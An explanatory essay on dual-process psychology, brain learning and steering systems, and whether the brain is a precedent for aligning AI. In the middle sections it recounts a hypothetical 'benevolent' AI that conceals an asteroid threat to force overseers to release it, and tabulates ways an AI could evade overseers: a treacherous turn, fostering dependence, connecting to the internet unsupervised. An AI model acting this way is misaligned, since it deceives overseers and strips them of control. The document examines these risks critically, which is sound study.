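# How far the human brain can guide the design of safe AI when its mechanisms are poorly understood

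## The two-systems picture of the mind and why AI designers draw on it

Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind, popularly known as System 1 and System 2. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, have borrowed this picture because it seems to show how a powerful planner can stay tied to older and simpler drives.

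A woman wants to go to the gym and knows that exercise would do her good, but two days in a row she stays in bed. So she signs up for a training programme that starts in two weeks, with three sessions a week, and pays in advance, counting on her dislike of wasting money to get her out of the house. This example is adapted from an online essay, *The AI Alignment Problem Has Already Been Solved*, which explains it as a negotiation between an old "monkey brain" and the cerebral cortex. In the popular vocabulary, System 1 kept her in bed for comfort, and System 2 came up with the advance payment for the sake of her health. Almost everyone has lived through something similar, which is probably why the explanation feels right. But it combines claims about psychology, anatomy and computation, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

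### Where the labels came from

In *Dual process theories*, the psychologist Jonathan Evans finds the two-systems idea in ancient Greek philosophy and in Freud. Zielonka's (2024) history of the subject adds William James's contrast between associative and true reasoning. The modern theories developed separately in several branches of psychology, and Evans and Stanovich (2013) point out that the researchers behind them often did not know of one another's work.

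In the study of reasoning, the term "dual process" first appeared in the title of a 1975 paper by Wason and Evans. *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008) describes the card puzzle that paper examined. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and the participant must decide which to turn over to test the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right answer is the A and the 7, because only an A without a 3 can break the rule. Most people choose the A and the 3, or the A alone. Wason and Evans found that people were drawn to whichever cards the rule mentioned. The participants showed no awareness of this and defended their choices as attempts to prove the rule true or false. Wason and Evans concluded that the choices had an unconscious cause and that the conscious reasoning came afterwards to justify them.

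Meanwhile, attention researchers were separating "automatic" from "controlled" processing, social psychologists "heuristic" from "systematic", and learning researchers "implicit" from "explicit". Keith Stanovich noticed the similarities. Kaj Sotala's essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts that Stanovich proposed System 1 and System 2 as a general version of these theories, built from the features that recurred across them. Evans later sorted those features into four clusters. The table gives the main features; "working memory" means the small store that holds whatever a person is currently thinking about.

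| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | unconscious, automatic, rapid, low effort, high capacity | conscious, controlled, slow, high effort, low capacity |
| Evolution | old, shared with other animals, nonverbal | recent, uniquely human, linked to language |
| Way of working | associative, parallel, tied to context | rule-based, sequential, abstract |
| Differences between people | independent of general intelligence and working memory | linked to general intelligence, limited by working memory |

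Evans left emotion out of his list but thought it clearly belonged with System 1. He also warned readers not to infer from the list's two columns that there are just two systems. He and Stanovich have since adopted the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing to distinguish two kinds of process without implying that there are two systems.

By then Daniel Kahneman had brought the older names to a far larger public in *Of 2 Minds*, the first chapter of his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He uses two arithmetic problems as examples. The answer to 2 + 2 comes to mind immediately, but working out that 17 × 24 is 408 takes a series of steps and enough attention that it would be unsafe to try while turning left into heavy traffic. Kahneman also put System 2 in charge of self-control, which is how his picture applies to the gym example.

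In the lecture *Two Systems in the Mind*, Kahneman (2012) supported the two-systems picture with an experiment in which people chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Those who had to keep seven digits in mind as they chose were more likely to take the cake. Taken at face value, the result means that resisting cake and remembering digits draw on the same limited resource. It doesn't explain where the wish for cake or the wish to be virtuous comes from. Kahneman apologised for the terms and called the two systems "fictitious characters" that don't correspond to distinct parts of the brain. He defended them as an aid to thought because people find it easier to follow a story about agents than a description of processes.

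### Three claims in one phrase

Readers who take the two systems literally can end up believing at once that people have two kinds of thinking, that the brain has two parts, and that the brain carries out two kinds of computation, meaning that it uses two different procedures to get from a problem to an answer. Psychologists can investigate the first claim by timing answers, distracting people and asking what they noticed, while the second is a matter of anatomy. Evans's 2003 article *In two minds* described a strong version of the theory that comes close to combining all three claims. In this version, people have an evolutionarily old set of subsystems that they share with other animals, and a recent, distinctively human system for abstract and hypothetical thought, amounting to "two minds in one brain".

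A chess program can show two kinds of behavior, perform two kinds of computation, or have two physical parts, and each can occur without the other two. If it always runs the same search on the same chip, sometimes for a tenth of a second and sometimes for an hour, anyone watching would describe two kinds of play, hasty and careful. If the search is instead divided between two identical chips, each taking half of the legal moves, and always lasts one minute, the machine has two parts but one procedure and one kind of play. A program on a single chip could also look up some moves in a stored table and work out others by search, pausing so that every move arrives after exactly a minute. It would then perform two kinds of computation in one part, but if the moves were equally good, a spectator could not tell that there were two.

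Sotala observes that when he works out 17 × 24, Kahneman's harder problem, the step 10 × 24 = 240 comes to him almost as automatically as 2 + 2. The whole problem is slower because he must remember that result while he works out 7 × 24, then add the two. On this account, slow thinking consists largely of fast steps that a person chains together through working memory. Sotala still allows for some machinery that only slow thinking uses, such as the memory store itself. But if he is broadly right, 2 + 2 and 17 × 24 can feel entirely different and still share most of their mental processes.

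The anatomical claim conflicts with Kahneman's own examples of System 1 activities, which include reading the words on a billboard, driving on an empty road and, for a chess master, finding a strong move. These skills become automatic only after years of learning, so System 1, as he uses the term, cannot simply be the old, inborn part of the brain.

In a 1982 book, the neuroscientist David Marr, who worked on vision, distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information, which help keep such claims apart. The top level describes what the system computes. The chess program, for example, takes a position and returns a strong move. The middle level describes the procedure, such as search or a stored table. The bottom level describes the physical material that carries out the procedure, which in an animal is tissue. The claim about two kinds of computation is about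 procedures, so it belongs at the middle level, even though Marr called the top level "computational". The claim about two brain parts belongs at the bottom. "Fast" and "effortless" don't fit any of the levels very well, because they describe the conditions under which a process runs, not its procedure. A psychologist could measure the speed and effort of all the gym-goer's thoughts without learning how she decided.

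### The brain parts and the reward signal

Readers need only a little anatomy to follow the arguments about AI. The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain and is important in perception, planning and language. The striatum lies beneath it, receives input from most of the cortex and helps select among possible actions. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, and the hypothalamus, a small structure just above the brainstem, are deeper still. Together they regulate bodily functions such as breathing and temperature, and many inborn drives such as hunger.

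Both the cortex and the brainstem do fast, automatic work, although popular accounts tend to put System 2 in the cortex and System 1 in everything below it. The visual cortex recognises a friend's face at once and without effort, which is System 1 work. The brainstem has its own visual centre, the superior colliculus, which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. It is mostly innate and detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain differently. In *Two subsystems*, part of a series he last revised in January 2026, he separates the parts that learn from scratch within a lifetime from the parts that do not. The parts that learn from scratch include the cortex and the striatum and make up more than 90 percent of the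 brain.

What connects the drives to the learning is the reward signal. It gives a learning system a running measure of how well things are going, and so shapes what the system comes to do. In the simplest scheme the learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward an action brings. After each attempt it receives an actual reward, r, and corrects the estimate:

new V = old V + α × (r − old V)

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1. If V is 2, the reward is 5, and α is 0.1, the surprise is 3, so the estimate rises by 0.3 to 2.3. Researchers call the surprise, r − old V, the reward prediction error. If the outcome is worse than expected, the error is negative and the estimate falls. Temporal-difference learning extends the rule to later rewards by adding to r the learner's estimate of the next situation's value. An action can then gain value because it leads to a promising situation,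 before any reward arrives.

Marblestone notes that some neurons in the brain respond much as the scheme's prediction error would require. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger that reaches the striatum in large amounts. This is one of the better cases of an explanation at all of Marr's levels: the quantity is the gap between expected and actual reward, the procedure is an update rule like the one above, and the tissue includes dopamine neurons and the striatum. But it explains only one signal, which is far from explaining how somebody decides to join a gym.

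An animal's brain can produce its own rewards. A young songbird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises its own version thousands of times. Marblestone describes how the bird's dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note is closer to the memorised song or further from it, even though the bird receives no food. The brain also adjusts this calculation to the situation. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal, and the song stays the same.

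### Why people who work on alignment look to the brain

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its designers or users intend. This is difficult when engineers train a system with rewards, because the reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and a capable learner may find unintended ways to score well. The human brain looks like a working example of a partial solution. People plan and invent far better than any other animal, yet hunger, fear and attachment to their children still shape how they use those abilities. *The AI Alignment Problem Has Already Been Solved* treats this as a precedent, and compares a gym-goer to a benign superintelligent AI whose human overseers keep vetoing its plans. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes asks more specifically whether engineers could make an AI that cares about others for the same underlying reason that people sometimes do,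 by running the same computation. His *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* presents the safe use of an AI built on the brain's principles as an open technical problem.

The hope also has some precedent in the system with which the company DeepMind learned to play Atari games in 2013, which drew on the brain's replay of past experience and on dopamine-like learning. Later progress relied much more on computing power and data, and the transformer, the design behind large language models, draws little on neuroscience. Marblestone argues that AI research has largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but has neglected the training signals that determine what networks learn. He expects neuroscience to be most useful there. The argument is reasonable, but DeepMind's borrowings made a system more capable, and it does not follow that the brain can also supply methods for making one safe.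 Marblestone cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers its own learning might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do next. Some want to work out the brain's mechanisms first, some would rather study AI systems directly, and others think humans are useful evidence even while the mechanisms are unknown. Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Does human thinking come in two kinds, and if so, can mathematics describe them better than the popular labels do? Can present methods reveal the procedure a brain follows, or only where and when its cells are active? Can anyone reconstruct how the cortex and the older drives came to work together? Would a lesson from an animal that evolved over millions of years hold for a machine that engineers can copy, retrain and redesign within months?

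## The view that evolution has already aligned a stronger mind with a weaker one

If evolution aligned a powerful planner with an animal's older drives, engineers might not be facing a new problem. *The AI Alignment Problem Has Already Been Solved* bases this case on a comparison between the gym-goer and a well-meaning AI that people keep overruling. The AI corresponds to a person's conscious, planning self, and the overseers correspond to the drives. The AI learns that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a few months, but tells nobody while it builds a device that could stop it. It reveals both so late that nobody has time to inspect the device, and people must either release the AI from their control or die. The gym-goer did something similar to her own reluctance when she paid for her training in advance.

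### From tool to trusted partner

The essay's history begins with an animal that could already learn, find food and mate. The cortex evolved in this animal, probably to deal with social and strategic problems that were too complicated for the older parts of its brain. The essay calls those parts the "monkey brain", but monkeys have a cortex too, so "older brain" is less misleading. A larger or cleverer cortex could spread only if it helped the whole animal leave descendants.

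The essay suggests that the older brain at first used the cortex like a "tool AI", which carries out a set task and interferes with nothing else. Later the cortex resembled an "oracle AI", which answers questions but takes no actions. As the cortex improved, animals did better if they let its planning guide more of what they did, provided the plans still led to food, safety and offspring.

The argument is strongest on how planning evolved. A planner that suddenly overrode instincts that had worked for millions of years would probably have been a defect, and natural selection would have removed it. But a planner with a few narrow uses could take on others gradually. Selection would have removed any change that made the animal cleverer but worse at staying alive, so capability and alignment had to grow together.

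The essay compares willpower to a blank cheque from the older brain, which cannot follow the planner's reasoning but sometimes lets it have its way because the results have been good enough. When the older brain refuses, the gym-goer stays in bed, an example of what philosophers call akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. The essay suggests that this trust became possible because people came to hold the older motives in abstract form. An animal that fears death runs from a predator, but a person can reason that death will still be bad in fifty years and start exercising now.

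A simple learning process could make a brainstem act as if it had formed an opinion of the cortex. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a mind in which a planning module sits on top of older instincts. When the two conflict, the winner depends partly on fixed rules and partly on which has earned more reward in the past. Suppose the brain keeps a running estimate of the reward from each, starting at 3 for instinct and 1 for planning, and planning actually earns 5 every time. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for planning rises to 1.4 after one use and 1.76 after two, and passes 3 on the seventh. Until then, something must make the animal try planning even though instinct has the higher estimate, which fits the essay's picture of planning being used sparingly at first.

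Alexander, who admits he doesn't know how true this story is, thinks AI systems might go through the same stages. Training would first produce reflexes and later a planner. For a while, the reflexes might sometimes override the planner, giving the AI weakness of will.

However, the running value records only the reward that planning has brought in, so a planner that brought in the same reward while working towards something else would earn the same trust. This problem is hard to ignore because the essay matches each self-control trick it lists with a way that an AI might get round its overseers.

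| An AI getting round its overseers | A person getting round their own drives |
|---|---|
| It behaves well until they trust it, then changes once they can no longer stop it (a "treacherous turn") | Making a productivity system pleasant to use, then adding unpleasant work once the habit has formed |
| It creates complex situations in which they rely on it for everything | Removing distractions before trying to concentrate |
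| It does what they want now, while shaping a future they cannot foresee | Making commitments and long-term plans |
| It connects itself to the internet to act without supervision | Building technology that communicates directly from the cortex |

The match is close for commitments and rather loose for distractions. The essay concludes that people are aligned imperfectly, but well enough for the older brain to let them partly "out of the box". It concedes that this judgment comes only from the planner, not the older brain.

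### The argument in five premises

The argument needs five premises, and each one asks something different of brain science.

1. The brain has an older, weaker part and a newer, stronger part. Anatomists would have to find two parts that really differ in age and in what they do, and say in what sense the newer one is stronger.
2. The newer part evolved under the older part's control. Biologists would need evidence about which circuits governed behavior at each stage. A wiring diagram of a living brain cannot supply this by itself, and whether anyone can recover the history is a separate dispute.
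3. The newer part still serves the older part's aims. Researchers would have to identify those aims independently of what people end up doing. Otherwise both eating and fasting would count as service.
4. An identifiable mechanism keeps it that way. Neuroscientists would have to find the signals involved and show that changing them changes what the planner pursues.
5. Humans and AI stand in the same relation as the two parts. Brain science can describe only one side of this comparison, but it could pick out which features of the brain's arrangement did the work, so that engineers could check whether an AI project has them.

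The first three premises would give engineers a precedent, but they could not copy it without the fourth. Critics of the essay challenge the fourth premise most strongly because so little is known about evolution's solution. Some evidence about it comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that connects reasoning with emotional signals. These patients can still analyse their options, yet they make disastrous decisions in ordinary life, which suggests that good planning depends on emotional signals. But the damaged region is itself part of the cortex, so the cases do not show an older structure controlling a newer one.

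In Asterisk, Marblestone cites mouse experiments from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the animal to seek company. In this case, an old, deep brain structure sets a social aim. Similar work on people is far harder. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes writes that almost nothing about the human hypothalamus can be measured. Its working units are microscopic clusters of neurons packed side by side, which brain scans and scalp recordings can't detect.

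### Genes and brains, and a further layer

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller instead treats an animal's genes as the weaker party and its whole brain as the stronger. Genes change slowly and perceive nothing, while a brain can learn and act within seconds. When Miller says that genes "want" an outcome, he means only that natural selection favors it. Animals began to evolve complex brains about 540 million years ago. The danger of a brain that learns from reward is that, if it treats the wrong things as rewarding, it gets steadily better at pursuing them.

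Miller illustrates this with a simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. They placed artificial creatures in a small virtual world with food, obstacles and predators. Each creature had an action network, which turned what it sensed into movements, and an evaluation network, which scored its situation as good or bad. The creature learned by adjusting its action network to get better scores. Its genes set the action network's starting state and fixed the evaluation network for life. The world gave no rewards. In the first generations, most evaluation networks were useless, so creatures learned to run towards predators or keep away from food. After many generations of selection, the creatures' scores tracked what kept them alive, so they quickly learned to act competently.

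This version needs no boundary between an old brain and a new one, so it avoids most of the doubts about anatomy. But it is a closer precedent for an engineer choosing a training signal than for an overseer supervising a machine at work. Genes build the brain, and selection depends on whether the animal reproduces, but genes cannot block a particular plan or take control away from the brain partway through.

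Success also means different things in the two versions. Alexander points out that the sex drive is evolution's stand-in for reproduction, and that people who know this still use contraception. By the essay's standard, these people are well aligned because the planner has found a safe way to satisfy an old drive, but by Miller's standard, their brains have failed to serve their genes.

Miller concludes that evolution relied on many specialised drives. An animal cannot learn whom to mate with by counting its surviving grandchildren, because that result comes far too late, so it needs inborn preferences that stand in for it. Finding food and avoiding disease require other drives. Miller therefore doubts that a single formula for human values could align an AI, and suggests that resisting hackers and looking after children, for example, will need different solutions. Byrnes agrees that the drives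 are many and complicated, but adds that an animal still does one thing at a time, so its brain must have some way of weighing them against each other.

In *Do We Still Need Scientists?* (2026), Tomer Barak, an AI adviser to a brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes the neocortex as having grown around the limbic system. The neocortex is the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, and the limbic system is a group of deeper structures involved in emotion, memory and drives. In Barak's account, the neocortex added reasoning and language but still depended on the limbic system for a sense of what mattered. Barak suggests that AI is now becoming a further layer, and that people should do for it what the limbic system does for the neocortex, because they have a stake in the outcome.

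Barak cares most about the connection between the layers. In his account, the brain's connection is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline. It detects conflicts between emotion and reasoning, learns which ones matter, and sends back signals that change how both are processed. A chat window only passes messages. A better interface would keep a lasting model of the user's values and compare the AI's answers with it. It would also flag subjects on which the AI is unreliable, slow down when the stakes are high, and record cases where the user overruled the AI and turned out to be right.

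These are sensible features, and a designer could want them without knowing any neuroscience. But an interface able to model someone's values and notice a conflict would itself be a capable AI system, and its users would have to trust its judgement too. The analogy also leaves out that the cortex and the limbic system share a body and cannot live without each other, whereas a sufficiently advanced AI might be able to keep its own power stations and factories running without people. Barak does say that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get its interface roughly right, and that people are trying to build theirs in about a decade.

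### Byrnes's objection: noble motives are inborn too

All of this assumes that the gym-goer's two wishes belong to different parts of her brain. Byrnes agrees that the brain has a part that learns and a mostly inborn part that steers it, but he denies that noble motives come from the first and base ones from the second. In a section of *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation* that he rewrote in June 2026, he gives the example of a person on hunger strike for freedom. Hunger feels to the striker like an intruding urge, while the wish for freedom feels like part of who they are. Byrnes traces both to inborn drives. He asks why freedom matters to the striker when ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills doesn't. Any answer raises the same question again, until the explanation reaches something that simply feels good or bad, and he thinks that feeling has to come from an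 inborn drive.

Byrnes gives three arguments for this. MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that learns from reward and plans ahead, would behave randomly forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start to pursue justice. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that organise parenting and sociability, and others for aggression. And a brain that only learned to predict its sensory input would learn facts about the world but have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

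The rodent findings are the strongest evidence, although Byrnes so far only expects them to extend to human ideals. The MuZero example shows that a learner of that type needs some reward. It shows less about learning by imitation, because a language model that has only learned to predict text can write a passionate defence of freedom without ever being rewarded for caring about it.

On Byrnes's account, the gym-goer's conflict is between thoughts. Her cortex proposes a thought, and the steering part judges it good or bad on balance. Suppose "I will go to the gym" scores −3 and "I will be healthy" scores +4. The combined thought, "I will go to the gym and so be healthy", then scores +1, and she goes. If she is tired and the gym thought drops to −6, the combination scores −2 and she stays in bed. Being healthy still appeals to her, though, so her cortex keeps looking for a plan that includes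 it, perhaps by adding the thought of impressing her friends. The brainstem's approval of health keeps this search going, even though the search feels like a noble cortex struggling against a lazy brainstem.

The cortex should also search just as hard for excuses to stay in bed. Byrnes thinks it does, but that these searches tend to stop early because elaborate plans for managing oneself involve thinking about oneself, which brings in pride and shame. A smoker who is trying to quit might begin to plan a visit to a friend who always has cigarettes. Once the plan includes the thought "I am arranging to break my promise", it becomes unpleasant and the planning stops. The same kind of reflection doesn't stop a plan to get to the gym. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, revised in July 2026, Byrnes describes willpower as the simplest of these plans, in which a person holds the thought of getting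 out of bed so firmly in mind that the comfort of the pillow cannot displace it.

If Byrnes is right, the question of trust between the older brain and the cortex never arose, because the cortex had no aims of its own. He compares the two parts to connected gears in a single machine. In one way this makes it easier to believe that the newer part serves the older, since every motive then starts from an inborn drive. But it also makes the precedent much less interesting. The essay presented the brain as a case in which a strong agent with its own goals became aligned with a weaker one, but in Byrnes's account there is only a learner and the signals that train it.

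### The exchange over willpower

Alexander was not persuaded by Byrnes and replied with examples from everyday experience. Stimulants make it easier for him to do the noble thing, while alcohol, tiredness and illness make it harder. This suggested to him that the two kinds of motive come from different places and that a drug can strengthen one connection and weaken the other. He also described trying to sit still in meditation with an itch. It felt as though some part of his brain was pushing him to scratch, not as though he was searching for a better way to describe the plan, and resisting still took effort after he had run out of new descriptions. His last example was that a person can know that flying is very safe and still be terrified on a plane, as though the knowledge had not reached a lower system.

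Byrnes answered the point about drugs by proposing that the brainstem penalizes any plan that requires concentration, and does so more when a person is tired or ill. In his account, stimulants reduce this penalty. This helps noble plans such as homework most, because they usually require concentration, as does the mental work of making them attractive. Alcohol may also make people worse at concentrating on anything.

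Byrnes thinks the brainstem detects an itch directly and forces attention towards it, which would make it hard to think about anything else. He asked Alexander to imagine an itch that caused thirty seconds of pain all over the body whenever he scratched it. Resisting it would take the same sort of willpower, even though avoiding pain is not a noble motive. Byrnes suggested that the fear of flying comes from a learned danger predictor, probably in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in fear. The predictor gives flying a very bad score, which repeated safe flights can change but conscious reasoning cannot simply override. He thinks evolution kept such predictors out of conscious control to prevent wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of earning the reward.

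These answers are plausible, but each adds a new mechanism to the theory. Byrnes still calls the penalty on concentration a hypothesis, and he doubts that anyone has tried to measure it. An experiment could help distinguish the two views. If stimulants only reduce the penalty on concentration, they should help a gambler through a long night of poker as much as they help a student through an essay. If they strengthen noble motives in particular, the student should benefit more.

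In *How is Willpower Possible?*, the philosopher Sripada (2012) points out that using willpower seems to require a person to want most to give in and, at the same time, to want most to resist. He rejects two earlier solutions because they allow too few kinds of self-control, and proposes a divided mind. That gives Alexander some support, but a division in the mind need not follow the boundary between the cortex and the brainstem. Byrnes's account also allows for rival motives, and he would place the source of both in the same few centimetres of tissue.

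### Checking the planner, and time to fail

Even if the older brain has the power to approve or refuse, it has very little ability to judge what it is approving. One reader of the essay objected that the benevolent AI in the asteroid story deceives its overseers, as the gym-goer in a sense deceives her drives. If a friendly AI deceives its overseers, they can no longer use honesty, one of the easier signs to check, to tell it from an unfriendly one. Byrnes's theory allows a more extreme case, in which the cortex devises a plan to alter the steering part by surgery. The steering part might rate this plan highly, since it has no understanding of the world and applies fixed rules to a crude summary. Byrnes warns against describing this as one part outwitting the other, but an engineer relying on the steering part to keep an AI safe would still have lost that safeguard.

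Some of the restraint that the essay credits to the older brain also comes from other people. Someone whose plans go too far beyond what others will tolerate may well end up in prison, because the others can plan too and there are more of them. Most people may therefore behave well in large part because they are roughly equal in ability. An AI far more capable than any person would have no human equals to restrain it.

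The same reader pointed out that brain architecture changes over many generations, so even rare failures could appear before a new design became common. Companies under competitive pressure release software much faster, and faults in rare situations show up after years of reliable use. Miller notes that quadrillions of animals lived and died during evolution's slow process, and that most species whose drives led them astray left no descendants. The animals alive today are the survivors, so the process looks more dependable than it was.

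Byrnes has a good reply to part of this. Evolution uses enormous amounts of trial and error even on problems an engineer would find easy, so the number of failures is weak evidence of how hard alignment will be for people. Engineers can also reason about a design in advance and test copies of it. But the essay's case for optimism depends on a gradual process, in which each increase in the planner's power had to succeed over many lifetimes before the next one came. A company that makes a much more capable model within a year skips that process and needs some other reason to think the model is safe.

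## The view that the brain has a learning part and a steering part

Byrnes looks for such a reason in the signals that train a brain during its lifetime. He calls the part that learns from scratch the Learning Subsystem, and the mostly inborn part that sends it training signals the Steering Subsystem. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. The cortex and striatum account for about 80 percent, and the cerebellum, at the back of the head, for about 10. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes lowered his estimate of the learning share from 96 percent in 2024, after deciding that two deep structures, the thalamus and the pallidum, didn't belong entirely to the Learning Subsystem.

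Byrnes says a part of the brain "learns from scratch" if its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only as it learns. The hippocampus, which stores memories of events, is the easiest example, because a newborn has the machinery for remembering but almost nothing to remember. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex also learns from scratch. The genes can still supply the rules by which connections change, the large-scale wiring between regions, and different learning speeds in different places, so he doesn't consider the cortex a blank slate. It could have 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 places and still fit his definition.

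The Steering Subsystem also changes with experience, but only in a few fixed ways. For example, one circuit in the hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, and this requires little more than a running count of wins. Byrnes compares the subsystem to what programmers call "business logic", such as the lines in a tax program that attach a certain form to every return from California.

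This division differs from the one between System 1 and System 2. A chess master's instant move and a beginner's laborious one both depend on the Learning Subsystem, because both players had to learn the game. Reading a billboard and flinching from a wasp are both fast and automatic, but only the reading had to be learned. In Byrnes's account, slow, deliberate thought also depends on the Steering Subsystem, since a person keeps working on 17 × 24 only while that subsystem favours the thought. Noble motives depend on it too, since he traces them, like base ones, to inborn drives.

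### Why a mouse needs two visual systems

A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird diving at it. Few mice would survive long enough to learn this by trial and error, so the escape response has to be inborn. *Two subsystems* describes a detector for such shapes in the mouse's brainstem, connected directly to a circuit that makes the mouse run.

The visual cortex could not do this job if it learns from scratch. It may well develop neurons that respond to expanding dark shapes, but which neurons do so will depend on chance and on what the mouse has seen. The genes cannot connect those neurons to the running circuit in advance, because no neurons in the visual cortex have this response until the mouse has learned. The mouse therefore needs a second, inborn visual system, and the same argument applies to other senses. In fruit flies, for example, smell signals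 go both to the mushroom body, where the fly learns associations, and to the lateral horn, which Byrnes matches to the steering side.

The neuroscientist David Linden has cited the brain's two sensory systems as an example of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes thinks having two is good engineering, and would put both in an AI. An inborn detector works from the first day, but only for things that mattered to thousands of generations of ancestors, while a learned one can pick out something as specific as the smell of one particular tree.

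This division creates a difficulty because people have strong feelings about things that no inborn detector could recognise. In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, and in Byrnes's theory that feeling comes largely from the Steering Subsystem. But his cortex learned the concept "scientist", and his genes could not have fixed in advance which neurons would store it. The brainstem has no such concept and no direct way to find those neurons. Cognitive scientists call this a symbol grounding problem, the problem of how an abstract symbol connects to anything outside the system of symbols.

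Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this with learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. He places them mostly in the striatum and nearby structures, and thinks there may be hundreds or thousands. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the cortex and learns to predict a single signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the one for crying. At first its predictions are worthless. But each time the Steering Subsystem triggers tears, or doesn't, the predictor strengthens its connections from the neurons that would have helped it predict correctly and weakens the others. Eventually the thought of kittens shivering in the rain is enough to make it predict tears.

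The neurons that represent the kittens could be anywhere in the cortex, and they differ from person to person. But the predictor's output always means "tears are likely", so the genes can connect it to inborn circuits in advance. The Steering Subsystem receives something like a scorecard for each thought, with entries for tears, goosebumps, danger and overall value, and needs no information about the thought's content.

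Laughter is one of the better-developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved as a signal of play, and researchers have found circuits for it in tickled rats. Byrnes suggests that these circuits respond to mild signs of danger when the animal is otherwise safe. On this account, a baby laughs at peekaboo because of that inborn rule, while its predictors learn which situations tend to trigger the rule. Because of this learning, the same person can later laugh at a joke about a tax inspector, which involves no physical play.

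### From a taste to a plan

Byrnes uses a slice of cake to illustrate how an inborn drive turns into a goal. Suppose a woman is about to try a kind of cake she has never eaten. Her cortex already has concepts for cakes, forks and bakeries, which it built by predicting what she would see, hear and feel next. The predictor for overall value assigns the thought of eating this cake a modest value of 2.

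She takes a bite of the cake. Taste signals go to her cortex and, separately, to a taste centre in her brainstem, where inborn circuits respond to sugar and fat according to how hungry she is. These circuits start her salivating and send out a value of 10. The prediction was 2, which is 8 too low, so with a learning rate of 0.5 it rises by 4 to 6. The predictor makes this change by strengthening its connections from the neurons that were active at the time, including those that represent this particular cake.

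A week later she thinks of the cake. Daydreams about cake sometimes lead to plans, and plans sometimes lead to cake, so temporal-difference learning has passed some of the cake's value back to the plans and daydreams. The daydream might now score 1, a plan to order a cake 3, and picking up the phone 5. Higher-scoring thoughts tend to displace lower-scoring ones, so her mind moves from the daydream to the phone. She now has an explicit goal, to order that cake for her birthday, and can revise her plan if the bakery is closed. She learned everything she knows about bakeries and birthdays, while her genes supplied a response to sugar and fat.

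The Steering Subsystem can also overrule a prediction. If the woman feels sick when she picks up the phone, another predictor signals that the call is likely to lead to eating, and her brainstem rates the plan lower, even though the cake won't arrive until next week. Byrnes explains a rat experiment in a similar way. The rats had learned to expect something bad from a cue for very salty water, but once they were short of salt, the cue attracted them. On his account, one predictor still predicted something bad while another predicted salt, and the hypothalamus gave more weight to the second because the rats needed salt.

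Byrnes admits that he has no rigorous model of the planning step and doesn't know what in the cortex distinguishes a serious plan from a fantasy. Cake is also an easy case, because taste directly signals whether the drive has been satisfied, while no sense organ detects loyalty or justice.

### Three categories of drive

An engineer who builds an AI on this pattern needs a substitute for the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes sorts the possible substitutes into three categories.

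| Category | Possible examples | Found in people? | Expected in a brain-like AI by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: needed for general intelligence | curiosity, attention to human speech | yes | yes |
| B: all other human drives | compassion, guilt, sense of fairness, hunger, disgust | usually | no |
| C: anything else a programmer might invent | raising a bank balance, designing a better solar cell | no | yes |

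Byrnes expects companies to take the shortest route to a capable machine by copying the Learning Subsystem and adding only the drives in category A. The obvious way to make it earn money is then to reward it when a bank balance rises. This would work well until the AI became clever enough to think of hacking the bank. Category C might include some very safe drives too. The most attractive is a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to program it. Compassion would have to come from category B, and nobody knows how the brain produces it.

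All this depends on social instincts being unnecessary for intelligence. Byrnes's main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, including some he has known well. They understand science, language and even ethics, and can carry out elaborate plans, but aren't moved by what is right. This is good evidence that an intelligent agent can lack compassion, but weaker evidence that it could lack social instincts altogether, because sociopaths have some. Byrnes notes that they would rather manipulate people than toys. He also suspects that an AI would need an inborn pull towards human speech and activity to learn anything useful about them, so some social instincts may belong in category A and others in category B.

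Jeff Hawkins, who also develops AI from ideas about the cortex, accepts a similar division of the brain but disagrees with Byrnes about the danger. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that a copy of the neocortex would have no more goals than a map does. Byrnes agrees about the neocortex but replies that nobody plans to build only that part, because a machine with no goals would do nothing. He argues that the safety of the finished machine depends on the steering part, which Hawkins leaves out.

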